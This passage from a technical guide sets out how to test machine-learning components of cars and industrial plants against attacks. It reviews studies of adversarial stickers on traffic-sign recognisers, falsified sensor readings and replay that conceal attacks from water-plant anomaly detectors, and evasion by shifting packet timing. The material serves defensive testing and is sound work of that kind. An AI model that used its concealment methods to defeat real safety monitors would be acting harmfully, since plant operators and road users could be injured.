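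The fallback can become the attacker's target. If the car brakes whenever its monitor finds something suspicious, an attacker can make it brake by triggering the monitor, without fooling the model. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) demonstrates a forced reaction in a simulation of cars that share sensor data by radio, where false data from another vehicle made a car brake hard on a clear road. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes roadside patches that people don't recognise as signs but commercial systems read as a sign the attacker has chosen.

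Such a patch shows that the lower speed limit is not always the safe one, because a car that slows from 120 to 30 km/h on a motorway may be hit from behind. The speed control should cap how sharply the car slows down for a sign and ignore a speed limit that makes no sense for the type of road. In the plant, an automatic shutdown on every alarm would let anyone with access to one sensor cut off the water supply. An operator or a second measurement should confirm the alarm before a shutdown, except where the fixed dosing limit applies.

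### A selection procedure

The following order puts the cheapest and most reliable decisions first.

1. Start from the risk treatment decision in the TARA. Ask whether the product needs the function at all, and whether the model needs authority to act without confirmation.
2. For each remaining risk, write down what would make each candidate defence fail. Prefer one that the attack on the model leaves untouched. A map passes this test for stickers, and a second camera model trained on the same images doesn't.
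3. Add training or filtering only for the risk that is left. Measure the loss of ordinary accuracy on the product's own data and the slowest processing time on its own chip, then repeat the break-even calculation with optimistic and pessimistic attack frequencies.
4. Analyse the defence as part of the product. The safety team looks for hazards from false alarms, delay and deleted objects, while the security team adds "attacker triggers the fallback" to the threat scenarios.
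5. Attack the complete chain again, with an attacker who knows the defence and has the same budget as before. Test separately how cheaply that attacker can trigger the fallback.
6. If the attack succeeds too often, return to the first step before adding another filter.

For the sign recogniser, this procedure gives a map check, driver confirmation where the map and sign disagree, and gentle braking for lower limits. The supplier can add adversarial training on stickers if accuracy on ordinary signs drops only slightly. For the plant detector, it gives flow and level checks, a separate dosing limit, and a detector such as PCA that tolerates some contaminated training data. The fifth step matters even for these simple measures, because an attacker who knows about the map check will look for a road where the map is wrong.

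## Testing the complete driving function

The car maker has to test attacks on the whole driving function as well as on the model, because a sticker that makes the model misread one video frame does not necessarily change the car's speed. The camera unit combines several frames, may keep an earlier reading in memory, and sends its result to a speed control that checks it against the map. Any of these steps can stop an attack, and some can make it worse.

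### Thirty attacks on four production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) measured how much the rest of the car affects attacks on traffic sign recognition. Their study, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, was presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025 and covers four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from best-selling brands in the United States. One car recognises only stop signs, two recognise only speed limits and one recognises both, so there are five functions to attack.

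The researchers rebuilt three published attacks that hide a sign from the recogniser: RP2, SIB and FTE. They computed each attack on two substitute models, printed the stickers and drove every car past them three times. Three attacks, two substitute models and five functions gave 30 combinations. An attack counted as successful only if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, either before passing a stop sign or while passing a speed limit sign.

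| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30, or 6.67% |

The attacks never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations and worked on every pass in the other two, both against the stop-sign function of the same car. The attack with the highest published success rate failed in every test, while the one with the lowest reached 100% on one function. Published success rates are therefore a poor guide to how an attack will perform on a particular car, so the buyer of a camera unit has to test that unit.

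The gap between 51.6% and 6.67% is partly due to the original papers mostly averaging over frames, while this study counted whole passes. The study also made only three passes per combination. By the calculation used for the sticker trials, no success in three passes is compatible with a true success rate of up to 63%. This limit can be calculated even when results never vary, although Wang and colleagues argue that significance can't be. They also estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but that figure counts all sales of five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four.

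### Signs that cars remember

To find out why so many attacks failed, the researchers parked each car in front of a sign, showed the sign for one or three seconds and then hid it. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past its position. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present in every run. These cars store the sign and its position until they have passed it, whereas ordinary object tracking typically drops a lost object within three seconds.

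With such a memory, a hiding attack has to work at every moment at which the car could detect the sign, because one correct reading is enough to store it. A false sign has to work only once. If an attack succeeds with probability $p$ at each of $N$ independent moments, the chances for the whole approach are

$$P_{\text{hide}} = p^N \qquad\text{and}\qquad P_{\text{false}} = 1-(1-p)^N$$

| Success at each moment | Hiding, $N=4$ | Hiding, $N=20$ | False sign, $N=4$ | False sign, $N=20$ |
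|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01% | almost 0 | 34% | 88% |
| 50% | 6% | almost 0 | 94% | almost 100% |
| 90% | 66% | 12% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 96% | 82% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

If the system makes 20 independent detection attempts during an approach, a hiding attack that works 90% of the time on each attempt succeeds on only 12% of approaches, because it must work every time. A false sign that works 10% of the time succeeds on 88% of approaches, because it needs to work only once. Ranking attacks by their frame-by-frame success in the laboratory would put these two in the wrong order.

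Real frames are not independent, because neighbouring frames show almost the same picture. A sticker that fails in one frame because of glare will probably fail in the next. If all the moments succeeded or failed together, both chances would equal $p$. The true chance usually lies between this case and the independent one, which means between 12% and 90% for the hiding attack above and between 10% and 88% for the false sign. Setting $N$ to the roughly 170 frames of an approach would greatly exaggerate the effect.

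### The study's own metrics

Wang and colleagues avoid counting single frames. They divide the detection distance $d$ into $n$ ranges and measure the share of frames $f_i$ on which the attack works in each range. With the car's speed $v$ and the time $t$ it needs to memorise a sign, their estimates for hiding attacks (SysHA) and for false signs, or appearing attacks (SysAA), are

$$\text{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,d/(nvt)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{SysAA} = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{n} (1-f_i)^{\,d/(nvt)}$$

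The exponent is the number of memorising periods that fit into one distance range. The formulas still treat those periods as independent, but there are far fewer of them than frames. If $t$ is one second, a normal approach of two to five seconds contains two to five periods.

These are the results for hiding a stop sign within 30 metres. The black-box figures are averages over six other models.

| Attack | White-box, average frame | White-box, SysHA | Black-box, average frame | Black-box, SysHA |
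|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

RP2 and FTE seem to do better against unknown models than against the model they were built for because the formula multiplies success rates across distances. A low rate in one distance range therefore sharply lowers the result for the whole approach. In the white-box test, RP2 worked on nearly all frames beyond 20 metres but on only 10% of those between five and ten metres. For the same reason, SIB's false stop sign reached 87.6% with white-box access and 64.2% with black-box access, well above its hiding attack, although the hiding attack had better frame-by-frame figures.

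The absolute values depend heavily on $t$, which nobody outside the manufacturers knows. The shortest display tested was one second, so the true time may be shorter. For RP2 at 30 mph, the formula gives 15% if the car needs one second and 2% if it needs half a second. The published 6.6% is an average over three speeds and many values of $t$.

The formula also casts doubt on how far the 28 failures apply to real roads. For safety, the cars drove at 5 mph, so a 50-metre approach took about 22 seconds, compared with less than four at 30 mph. If a sticker hides the sign in 90% of one-second periods, it would succeed on roughly 10% of the slow passes but two-thirds of the fast ones. Memory can't fully explain the failures either, because the one car without it resisted all six attacks and the one car that the stickers fooled had it.

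The sticker in the car maker's requirement instead makes the unit read a "30" as an "80". Whether this succeeds depends on a design rule that Wang and colleagues mention but did not test. If the unit keeps its first stored reading, the sticker has to work at long range, where it covers only a few pixels, but if a later reading replaces an earlier one, it has to work only in the last few metres. The car maker should ask the supplier which rule the unit follows, or find out by swapping two signs during an approach.

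### What later attacks add

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* reports a later test of false signs on production cars. Ma and colleagues used a text-to-image model to make disguised roadside patches. They drove two commercial cars past the patches ten times per scenario and moved each car away between runs to clear its memory. The false "5 km/h" or "children crossing" sign appeared on the display in 97% of runs. This rate can't safely be compared directly with the 6.67% because the cars were different and the attack was stronger, but the higher rate fits the any-moment calculation.

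An attack that changes a car's display does not necessarily make the car brake. Ma and colleagues tested the car's reaction only in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, with ten runs per attack. Their false stop sign made the car stop every time, while three older attacks never did. One of these, SIB, had fooled the detector it targeted on 98.6% of test images, but it worked only from about 15 metres, too late to influence the car. The new false sign worked from 30 metres. The any-moment formula therefore applies only to moments that leave the car enough time to act.

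Most new attacks are published without a test of the complete driving function. Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026), in *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, fooled sign classifiers with near-infrared light, which people can't see, and tested 12 models at up to 20 metres. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) covers patches printed on A4 paper and placed along the edge of a sign. Both papers justify adding an attack to the test list, but neither gives a success rate against a car. *AD²* (2026) notes that attack research rarely lets the car's reaction change what the camera sees next. In its CARLA tests, which did allow this, disturbing only some of the frames was enough to degrade the driving.

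Cars that steer directly from camera images have no stored sign to protect them. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), patterns shown on a phone screen made a physical test platform steer as the attacker intended in both environments tested.

Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, survey eight kinds of attack and conclude that sensor input is the most exposed surface, because patches, printed signs and lights are cheap and need no access to the model. This ranking reflects how easy an attack is to try. It is more convincing for false signs than for hidden ones, because the NDSS results show that cheap attempts to hide a sign often fail. Gupta and Passerone also criticise studies for using different data, attackers and metrics. They propose reporting collisions, time to collision, emergency braking and lane departures alongside the attack success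 rate, and stating the number of trials and the attacker's knowledge. A car maker can use the same list in its test reports.

### Four levels of testing

Each level below adds a part of the real car. The costs are rough estimates for the sign recogniser, except the track cost, which comes from the NDSS study.

| Level | What it can show | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded drives | Whether an attack survives frame combination and memory | The effect of the car's reaction on later images | Computing time only; thousands of approaches a day |
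| Simulation | The car's reaction, including dangerous situations and traffic behind it | Whatever the renderer gets wrong | Weeks to build and check, then minutes per approach |
| Hardware in the loop | The shipped unit with its compressed model, timing and messages | Real optics, glare and infrared light | A bench and a development unit; about 360 approaches an hour |
| Test track | Real light, lens, sticker and vehicle | Rare conditions and, often, normal speeds | About three minutes per pass, plus track, car and driver |

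The team can start with recorded drives, since it already has them. It pastes the sticker into every frame of an approach and runs the complete recognition software on the result. It can test planning software in a similar way. In *Off the Rails* (2026), a patch raised one planner's rate of near-collisions from 4.9% to 22.8% of recorded situations.

In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) checked how well such results predict real driving. They applied 72 disturbances, such as rain, blur and sensor noise, first to recorded data and then to the live sensors of a Volkswagen Passat on a public street. For a model that steers from camera images, the steering error on recorded data had a rank correlation of 0.56 with failures on the road, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A glass-like blur caused a small error on recorded data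 but made the car oversteer at the three highest strengths, while raindrops caused more than three times that error and the car still completed the route at full strength.

None of the five worst disturbances offline was among the five worst on the road. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each setting seems to have had only one run, so many tie for worst. The disturbances were also natural, not optimised attacks. But the correlation alone is a good reason not to drop an attack just because it looked mild on recorded data.

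In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the engineers feed video to the real camera unit through its sensor interface or a screen and read the unit's messages on the vehicle network. At 30 frames per second, each altered frame has to arrive within 33 milliseconds. Five of the camera disturbances that Lambertenghi and colleagues tried were too slow, and one simulation of snow for lidar took about 36 seconds per scan. Computing a sticker in advance avoids most of this delay. The bench also has to send speed and position signals that match the video. Otherwise, a unit with sign memory does not register that it has passed the sign, and a reading from one trial can distort the next.

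Running the same attacks in software alone, on hardware and with a real vehicle makes the results comparable. *MetAdv* (2025) describes a platform built on CARLA that runs 23 digital and 10 physical attacks at all three levels.

### Is the simulator credible for attacks?

A simulator that is good enough for testing brakes may not be good enough for testing adversarial stickers, because an attack can depend on small differences in colour and sharpness that a driver would not notice. To check this, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, reconstructed seven real scenes from photographs, attached a sticker digitally and rendered it from many positions. They then printed the same sticker, photographed it on the real object and compared the attack's success rates in the rendered images and the photographs from matching positions. As a baseline, they also pasted the flat sticker into the rendered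 images, as many evaluations do.

| Distance and viewing angle | Printed sticker | Reconstructed scene | Pasted sticker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m, under 15° | 62.6% | 58.6% | 50.0% |
| Under 1 m, over 45° | 0.2% | 0.0% | 59.9% |
| 1 to 3 m, 15° to 45° | 49.0% | 53.4% | 47.2% |
| Over 3 m, under 15° | 24.7% | 42.2% | 13.9% |
| Over 3 m, 15° to 45° | 20.2% | 34.8% | 8.3% |
| All positions | 45.3% | 46.0% | 51.7% |

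Overall, the reconstructed scene comes within one percentage point of the real-world result. Yuan and Zhang report this as 99.30% agreement, against 93.54% for pasting, but errors in opposite directions cancel out in that figure. Beyond three metres, where a car spends nearly all of its approach, the reconstruction overestimates the attack's effectiveness by 15 to 17 percentage points and is less accurate than simple pasting. It is still the better first filter, because pasting underestimates the attack at that range and would discard stickers that work.

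The comparison also covers only success rates. Two methods can both report 45% and succeed on different images, which matters a great deal when one correct reading defeats a hiding attack. A team should therefore compare outcomes view by view, in this order:

1. Run the recogniser on clean signs in the simulator. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that two common detectors did worse on CARLA images than on real ones. If that happens here, some "successful" attacks are just rendering errors.
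2. Add a plain grey sticker and a random pattern. They should cause about as many errors as they do outdoors.
3. In the outdoor check of printed stickers, include some that fail in simulation, and compare the results for each distance and light condition.
4. Replay a few complete track runs and check that the simulated unit stores and displays the sign at the same point.

The team should set the permitted difference between simulator and outdoor results beforehand, and use the simulator only for conditions in which it passed. A small outdoor sample can't support a strict limit. With 30 approaches and a success rate of 30%, the uncertainty is about 16 percentage points either way, and reducing it to five points takes more than 300 approaches.

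### Choosing the cases for the track

Wang and colleagues needed over two hours per car to drive past 14 signs three times each, or about three minutes per pass. Two days on a track therefore allow about 300 passes, and the light changes during that time. 300 passes are too few to measure the success rate of every attack, so track tests should mainly check whether the bench results can be trusted.

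Attacks with a high predicted success rate are the most useful for checking the bench's predictions. If the bench predicts 80% and the attack fails in all ten passes, the prediction is almost certainly wrong. If it predicts 5%, ten failures in a row would happen 60% of the time even if the prediction were correct, so the team learns almost nothing from them.

In the earlier example, attacks succeeded on 110 of 1,000 approaches. After replaying these on the bench, the team might sort those that still succeed into six groups by cause, then test the strongest sticker from each group in ten passes on the track. Track testing matters most for attacks that a screen can't reproduce, such as infrared light, and testing four of them would take another 40 passes. Ten stickers drawn at random from those that failed on the bench should also get five passes each, to check whether the bench is screening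 out attacks that work on the track. With 50 passes for clean signs and grey stickers, the total is 200, or about ten hours.

The team should drive at the speeds named in the requirement, because a slow test favours the attacker in some cases and the car in others. It needs a safety driver and a track with no other traffic. It also has to prepare the map, because a temporary sign on a test track is not in any map. The map check would otherwise block every attack and make the design look safer than it is. For the stickers that fool the camera unit, the team should make further passes with a test map that contains the attacker's false limit.

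## Testing machine learning in industrial plants

A car maker can test a prototype against adversarial stickers on a closed track repeatedly, budget permitting, but a plant owner usually has only one plant, and it is in use, for example supplying a town with water. An attack test on it could interrupt the supply, cost money or injure someone. For this reason, Pramadi, Spyridopoulos and Kumar (2026), in *Enabling End-to-End APT Emulation in Industrial Environments*, call such tests on live systems impractical.

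Plants also keep their equipment for decades. Malikussaid and Sutiyo (2025) point out in *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race* that many plants still read sensors and command pumps over Modbus, a 1979 protocol that has no way to check who sent a message. Owners can't easily make old controllers sign their readings, so testers have to assume that an attacker on the network can falsify some of those readings.

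An attacker will usually control only some of a plant's sensors, because the sensors connect to several controllers, perhaps in different buildings, and taking over one controller gives access only to the sensors attached to it. The attacker can change those few readings by a lot but cannot change the rest.

Attack data is also scarce. Plants record years of normal operation but hardly any attacks, so detectors usually learn from normal data alone, as Ozbek and colleagues note. Researchers reuse the same few recordings. SWaT, the water-treatment data set that Ozbek and colleagues contaminated, covers 11 days and contains 36 attacks, so missing two more attacks lowers a detection rate by almost six percentage points.

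### Physical limits on the attacker

Let $s$ be the plant detector's anomaly score, $x$ the true readings and $\delta$ the attacker's false changes. A realistic test solves this problem:

$$\min_{\delta}\; s(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \delta_i = 0 \ \text{ for } i \notin C, \qquad g(x+\delta) \le b$$

$C$ is the set of sensors the attacker controls. Each line of $g(x+\delta) \le b$ is a physical limit, such as the height of a tank or the rule that a stopped pump moves no water.

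*Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2025) writes the limits in this form and counts an attack as successful only if the altered reading satisfies them and also fools the model. By that measure, ordinary PGD succeeded on 32.8% of SWaT readings, while an attack that took the limits into account succeeded on 91.2%. On WADI, recordings from a water-distribution testbed in Singapore, the figures were 1.0% and 25.6%. A team that ran only PGD would have badly underestimated the attacker. The limits for these two plants were mild, though, because they included only linear relations extracted from normal data, and a real process would rule out more altered readings.

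The effect of a falsified reading also depends on where the attacker changes it. If the attacker changes it on the line between the historian and the detector, only the detector receives the false value. If the attacker changes it at the sensor, the controller also receives the false value and acts on it, so the same value has to both deceive the detector and cause the damage. *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems* (Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues, 2019) cites an earlier study of this harder case, which found no effective attack even for an attacker who knew the detector's internals and the future state of the plant. A test report should therefore state which position it assumes.

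### A tank with three sensors

Take again the tank with a floor area of 10 square metres. Normally 15 cubic metres of water flow in and out every hour, the level stays at 2 metres, and the tank overflows at 3. Every six minutes the detector receives the level $L$ (in metres), the inflow $Q_{\text{in}}$ and the outflow $Q_{\text{out}}$ (both in cubic metres an hour). Six minutes is a tenth of an hour, so a surplus of one cubic metre an hour raises the level by one centimetre per reading. With a tolerance of one centimetre for noise, the physical limit is

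$$\big|\,L_{t+1} - L_t - 0.01\,(Q_{\text{in}} - Q_{\text{out}})\,\big| \le 0.01$$

An image-style attack might lower a single level reading by 5 centimetres. This breaks the limit because inflow and outflow are equal, so the water level cannot have dropped. Even if the model accepts the reading, a simple calculation can show that it is false.

The attacker then opens the inlet valve. The true inflow rises to 25 cubic metres an hour, but the outlet pump can move at most 20, so the level climbs 10 centimetres per reading and the tank overflows after an hour.

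| Sensors under the attacker's control | Best lie that fits the physics | Reported level when the tank overflows |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Level rises 9 cm per reading | 2.9 m |
| Level and outflow | Outflow of 20, level rises 4 cm per reading | 2.4 m |
| Level and inflow | Inflow of 15, constant level | 2.0 m |

The attacker can hide everything by falsifying the level and inflow sensors, but almost nothing by falsifying the level sensor alone. If both sensors connect to the same controller, one break-in is enough, so the tester should take $C$ from the wiring diagram, one controller at a time. Connecting the two sensors to different controllers may be a cheap defence. If the detector also receives the valve position, the attacker has to falsify that too, because an inflow of 15 doesn't fit a fully open valve.

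A slower attack gets past the check by falsifying only the level sensor. If the attacker adds just one cubic metre an hour, the level rises one centimetre per reading, which is within the tolerance, so they can report a constant 2 metres until the tank overflows ten hours later. Adding up the errors over several hours would reveal the attack. But a flow meter that reads 1% too high produces an error of 36 centimetres a day even without an attack, so somebody has to correct for such offsets regularly.

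The test program has to check physical limits in physical units, because enforcing them on rescaled readings can invalidate the whole test. Most models receive rescaled readings, with each sensor's average subtracted and the result divided by its spread. *GenAI-FDIA* (2026), on false data in power grids, describes how a limit enforced on rescaled values fails when the program converts them back. Suppose inflow averages 15 cubic metres an hour with a spread of 2, and outflow averages 12 with a spread of 4. If each flow is half a spread above its average, the rescaled values are equal, but the actual flows are 16 and 14 cubic metres an hour.

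### The first evasion studies

Zizzo and colleagues attacked a detector for SWaT built on an LSTM, a neural network for sequences. The detector predicted each reading from the previous ones and raised an alarm when the accumulated error grew too large. The attacker knew how the detector worked, had an almost perfect model of the plant, apart from sensor noise, and could change what the detector received without affecting the controllers.

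Their simplest attack fed the detector's own prediction back to it as a sensor's next reading, so the prediction error on that sensor was zero. When this wasn't enough, they optimised the false readings over the whole incident, adding one sensor at a time to the attack until no alarm remained.

When the detector monitored 12 flow and level sensors, it found 24 of 34 incidents, and the attacker could hide 23 of those by falsifying 2.87 sensors on average. When it also monitored pumps and valves, 26 signals in all, it found 29 incidents, and the attacker could hide 27 by falsifying 3.74 signals on average. The three failures across both setups came from sensor noise that the attacker couldn't predict. Against a newly trained copy of the detector, 18 of the 23 attacks and 15 of the 27 still worked. An attacker would probably have to falsify more signals in a plant that also runs physical checks,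 because the false readings in these tests only had to get past the neural network.

*Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) put more realistic limits on the attacker. The experiments used WADI and BATADAL, a simulated water network for a whole city. The white-box attacker adjusted readings within each sensor's normal range until the detector's score fell. The black-box attacker knew only that the detector used deep learning. This attacker trained a separate network on recorded normal operation and used it to make abnormal readings look normal. The paper compared both attacks with replay, in which the attacker sends old recordings. The table gives the detector's recall.

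| Sensors under the attacker's control | No concealment | Replay | White-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BATADAL, all 43 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| BATADAL, one controller | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| WADI, all 82 | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| WADI, one controller | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

On WADI, changing four of the 82 sensors was enough to reduce recall to 0.12. A black-box attacker who controlled all the sensors needed only 16 hours of recordings to reduce recall to 0.24.

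In Erba and colleagues' tests on BATADAL, replaying old readings through one controller worked about as well as the two sophisticated attacks. Their results therefore only partly support their conclusion that replay fails unless the attacker controls at least 95% of the signals. They attribute the failure to old readings not matching the live ones beside them. Replay is also the easiest attack to run, so it belongs in every test.

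They then tried their methods on the running WADI testbed. The detector caught four of five physical manipulations when they were not concealed, and none when falsified readings concealed them. The researchers simulated the falsification and gave the attacker access to every sensor, so the trial is stronger evidence that the computation is fast enough (about 5 milliseconds per reading for the black-box method) than that a break-in would succeed.

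*Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Cybersecurity Defences in Industrial Control Systems* (2020) is the weakest of the three as evidence. Anthi, Williams and colleagues attacked two classifiers that had learned to recognise attacks on a small model of a power grid, and reported that F1 fell by 16 points for a random forest and 20 for a decision tree. However, the random forest's printed scores, 0.67 before the attack and 0.57 after, give a drop of 10 points. Even 0.67 is poor, since always choosing the more common class scored 0.58 in an earlier step of the study. At most settings, the altered records raised the random forest's score. The attack also did not keep voltages and currents consistent with each other, so some of the altered records may describe a grid that can't exist.

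### What newer work adds

Recent detectors use the plant's physics directly. Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour (2026), in *PIA*, gave a language-model agent a description of the BATADAL network and a year of normal data. The agent proposed relations, such as the one between a pump's flow and the pressure it adds, tested each against the data and kept about twenty. The finished detector consists of fixed formulas and runs without the language model. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the agent, the detector reached an F1 of 0.878 on seven test attacks, compared with 0.504 for the best of six conventional detectors. Four of the attacks replayed or shifted readings to hide their effects. The new detector kept its alarm on for 82% to 99% of the duration of each of these four, and no conventional detector exceeded 36% on any of them.

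It largely missed one attack, as did all the others. The attacker changed a tank level reading only on its way to a controller, while the reported level stayed in its normal range.

The design took about three minutes, so even a small waterworks could build such checks. But the seven attacks come from an old competition, and none targeted this detector. An attacker could also use the same method. Agents that received only unnamed signals and a one-sentence description still reached 0.858, so someone with a copy of the historian could probably work out most of the physical relations and then design an attack that satisfies them.

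Physical rules also can only check what the plant's meters measure. In *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, Nijsse, Su and colleagues (2026) extracted rules automatically from SWaT data. Five rules caught 12 of 35 attacks, and nine caught 20. They also used the rules to screen training data in a simulation where several plants train one detector together and some supply poisoned data. Screening prevented 78% of the loss in detection that the poisoned data would otherwise have caused, even though the attacker had adjusted the data to satisfy the rules.

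An attacker who uses a simulation of the plant to fake readings needs the simulation to be accurate. *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025) tested an attacker whose simulation was slightly wrong. A detector that looks for changes in a signal's pattern raised the alarm soon after the attack began. CUSUM, a running sum of errors like the one proposed for the tank, raised it much later, and only barely.

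Detectors that monitor network traffic count packets in fixed time windows, so attackers can sometimes evade them by changing when packets are sent. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi, 2026) describes a method that shifts packets by up to a second to move them across window boundaries, without access to the detector. It hid 96% of the windows of one slow flooding attack from a neural network, but under 2% for four other kinds of attack. Some of the 96% were windows that the method had emptied, leaving nothing to classify. For comparison, the researchers also changed the computed features directly, and roughly 44% to 67% of the resulting windows were arithmetically implausible, for example because the packet count didn't fit the duration.

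### Inspection cameras and maintenance models

All of these experiments tested attacks on process readings or network traffic. Because none tested an attack on an inspection camera or a maintenance model on a working production line, the threat analysis for those systems has to start with who would gain from attacking them.

A parts supplier gains if faulty parts pass the customer's inspection. A saboteur gains from either error, since rejecting good parts can stop a line as effectively as passing bad ones. The camera's distance, angle and lighting hardly change, so a printed mark or a patch of coating has to work from only one view, unlike a sticker on a road sign. But the mark has to go on every faulty part, and a worker may notice it. Poisoning the training data may be easier. If the plant retrains its model on parts that workers passed after the model rejected them, a worker who keeps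 marking one kind of scratch as harmless teaches the model to accept it.

Random manual checks limit the damage. Suppose a line makes 10,000 parts a day, 1% are faulty, and an inspection camera catches 95% of those, so five get through each day. If an attacker can hide half of all faulty parts from the camera, about 52 get through. Someone who measures 100 accepted parts a day would normally find a faulty one about every 20 days, but about every two days during the attack.

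The inspection model is also the easiest plant model to test physically. During a product changeover, the team can send marked parts through the station, as long as it numbers them and makes sure it removes every one afterwards.

A service company paid per repair gains if a maintenance prediction model reports false wear, and someone selling a used machine gains if the model misses real wear. A saboteur wants a bearing to fail without warning. An attacker could falsify the historian or remount a vibration sensor badly. Physics also limits the attacker here, because vibration has to fit the machine's speed and load. The closest published evidence is digital and comes from the verification competition, where permitted changes to sensor readings made some of the networks for aircraft parts break their requirements. In a plant, a technician can take an independent reading with a handheld vibration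 meter and check the prediction against every part removed from a machine.

### Where to test

| Place | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Whether false readings hide a known incident | How controllers react to false readings |
| Digital twin, a simulation kept in step with the plant | Controllers' reactions, dangerous incidents | Wear, and anything the model gets wrong |
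| Physical testbed | Real noise, protocols and timing | The size and layout of this plant |
| Altered copy of live data | Today's noise and drift | Any physical attack |
| Planned shutdown | The plant's own valves, pumps and controllers | Normal load, most dangerous states |

Testing starts with recorded data because it is inexpensive. If the recordings contain no attacks, the team can insert some. *Recovering Process Variables from Industrial Network Traffic via Search-Based Optimization* (2026) describes four scenarios based on two known SWaT attacks, with each scenario inserted into normal recordings at 20 different times. When a scenario changed a tank level, the matching valve, pump and flow readings changed with it, without sudden jumps. The 80 cases differ mainly in timing, so catching all of them is only weak evidence that a detector would catch a different kind of attack.

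A digital twin lets the team safely test attacks that would overflow a tank. Malikussaid and Sutiyo also have a learning attacker and a learning defender compete inside one. They warn that a twin becomes less accurate as equipment wears or the process changes, so the team should replay last month's normal operation through it before each round of tests to check that it still matches the plant. A twin that is itself a neural network needs more care because it can also be attacked. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (2026) describes attacks on a network that stands in for a simulation of a nuclear plant's cooling. The attacks change at most 10 of the network's 102 inputs and keep them all within normal operating ranges. A twin based on equations is safer for judging whether an attack is physically possible.

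Few companies can afford a physical testbed, and those that exist are small. SWaT treats about 1.1 cubic metres of water an hour, less than a tenth of the flow through the example tank. Pramadi and colleagues built a virtual testbed from mostly open-source parts. It includes an office network, because attackers often enter through it. The testbed is better for testing how attackers get into the plant than for testing sensor noise.

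The fourth option deserves more use than it gets. The detector works on a one-way copy of the plant's readings, so the team can run a second detector on the same live feed and falsify the readings sent to it without any false value reaching a controller. The team must also keep the second detector's alarms from reaching the operators.

A planned shutdown is the only chance to manipulate the real process. The operator could fill the tank with clean water to 20 centimetres above its usual level, with the fixed dosing limit active and an agreed stopping point. Half an hour of this gives real readings of an abnormal state, which the team can reuse in concealment tests for years, until someone replaces a sensor or a pump.

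### Who can run each test

The company that built the detector has its parameters and can run white-box attacks before delivery. It doesn't know which sensors share a controller in the customer's plant, so it will probably test on SWaT or another customer's data. The integrator knows the wiring and can run tests on the live copy. The plant operator owns the recordings and knows which incidents would hurt people, and only the operator can approve a test during a shutdown.

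IEC 62443 addresses the maker and the integrator in separate parts, and both can easily miss a necessary test. The maker may report good results on a public data set, and the integrator may show that alarms reach the control room, while nobody tests whether a concealed overdose in this plant would trigger an alarm.

The operator, integrator and maker can close the gap by filling in one attack specification together. The operator's process engineers write the goal and the physical limits, the integrator lists the sensors behind each controller, and the maker states what an attacker could learn about the model. The maker also has to supply a version of the detector that accepts recorded readings and returns the score, because the other two can't run the test without it. Integrators who chose the sensors and set the thresholds are checking their own work, so the operator should have someone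 else repeat the test for incidents that could hurt people.

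## Running the tests automatically when software, data or models change

The result of an attack test applies only to the model version tested. The sign recogniser's supplier may train several new versions a week, and the plant's integrator retrains the detector when the process drifts. If people have to start every test by hand, they will eventually skip one. Software teams avoid this with continuous integration, in which a server builds and tests the product after every change. A release gate is a check in that process that a build or model must pass before moving to the next stage.

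Machine learning teams have extended this practice to data and models under the name MLOps. *Trustworthy Data- and ML-Ops for Intelligent Transportation Systems and Logistics* (Cinà, Scodeller and colleagues, 2026) describes MLOps as covering automated retraining, versioned workflows and continuous monitoring of accuracy and robustness. Automated retraining creates a security problem because a model can change even when no developer has edited any code. A server that monitors only the code could train a model on a contractor's poisoned labels and not test it against attacks afterwards.

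### Tiers and triggers

By rough estimate, replaying a stored sticker takes milliseconds and a pass on a test track takes minutes, so the team can't run every test after every change. It can sort the tests into three tiers by how long they take.

| Tier | Sign recogniser | Plant detector | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick checks, on every change | Hashes, signatures and file formats; 1,000 stored stickers; PGD on 200 fixed images | Stored false readings for each known incident | Minutes |
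| Candidate tests, on every model that might ship | All attacks in the specification, checks for gradient masking, backdoor scan | New concealment attacks on recordings, one controller at a time | A night |
| System tests, before release | Recorded drives, then the bench, then the track | Digital twin, then an altered copy of live data | Days to weeks |

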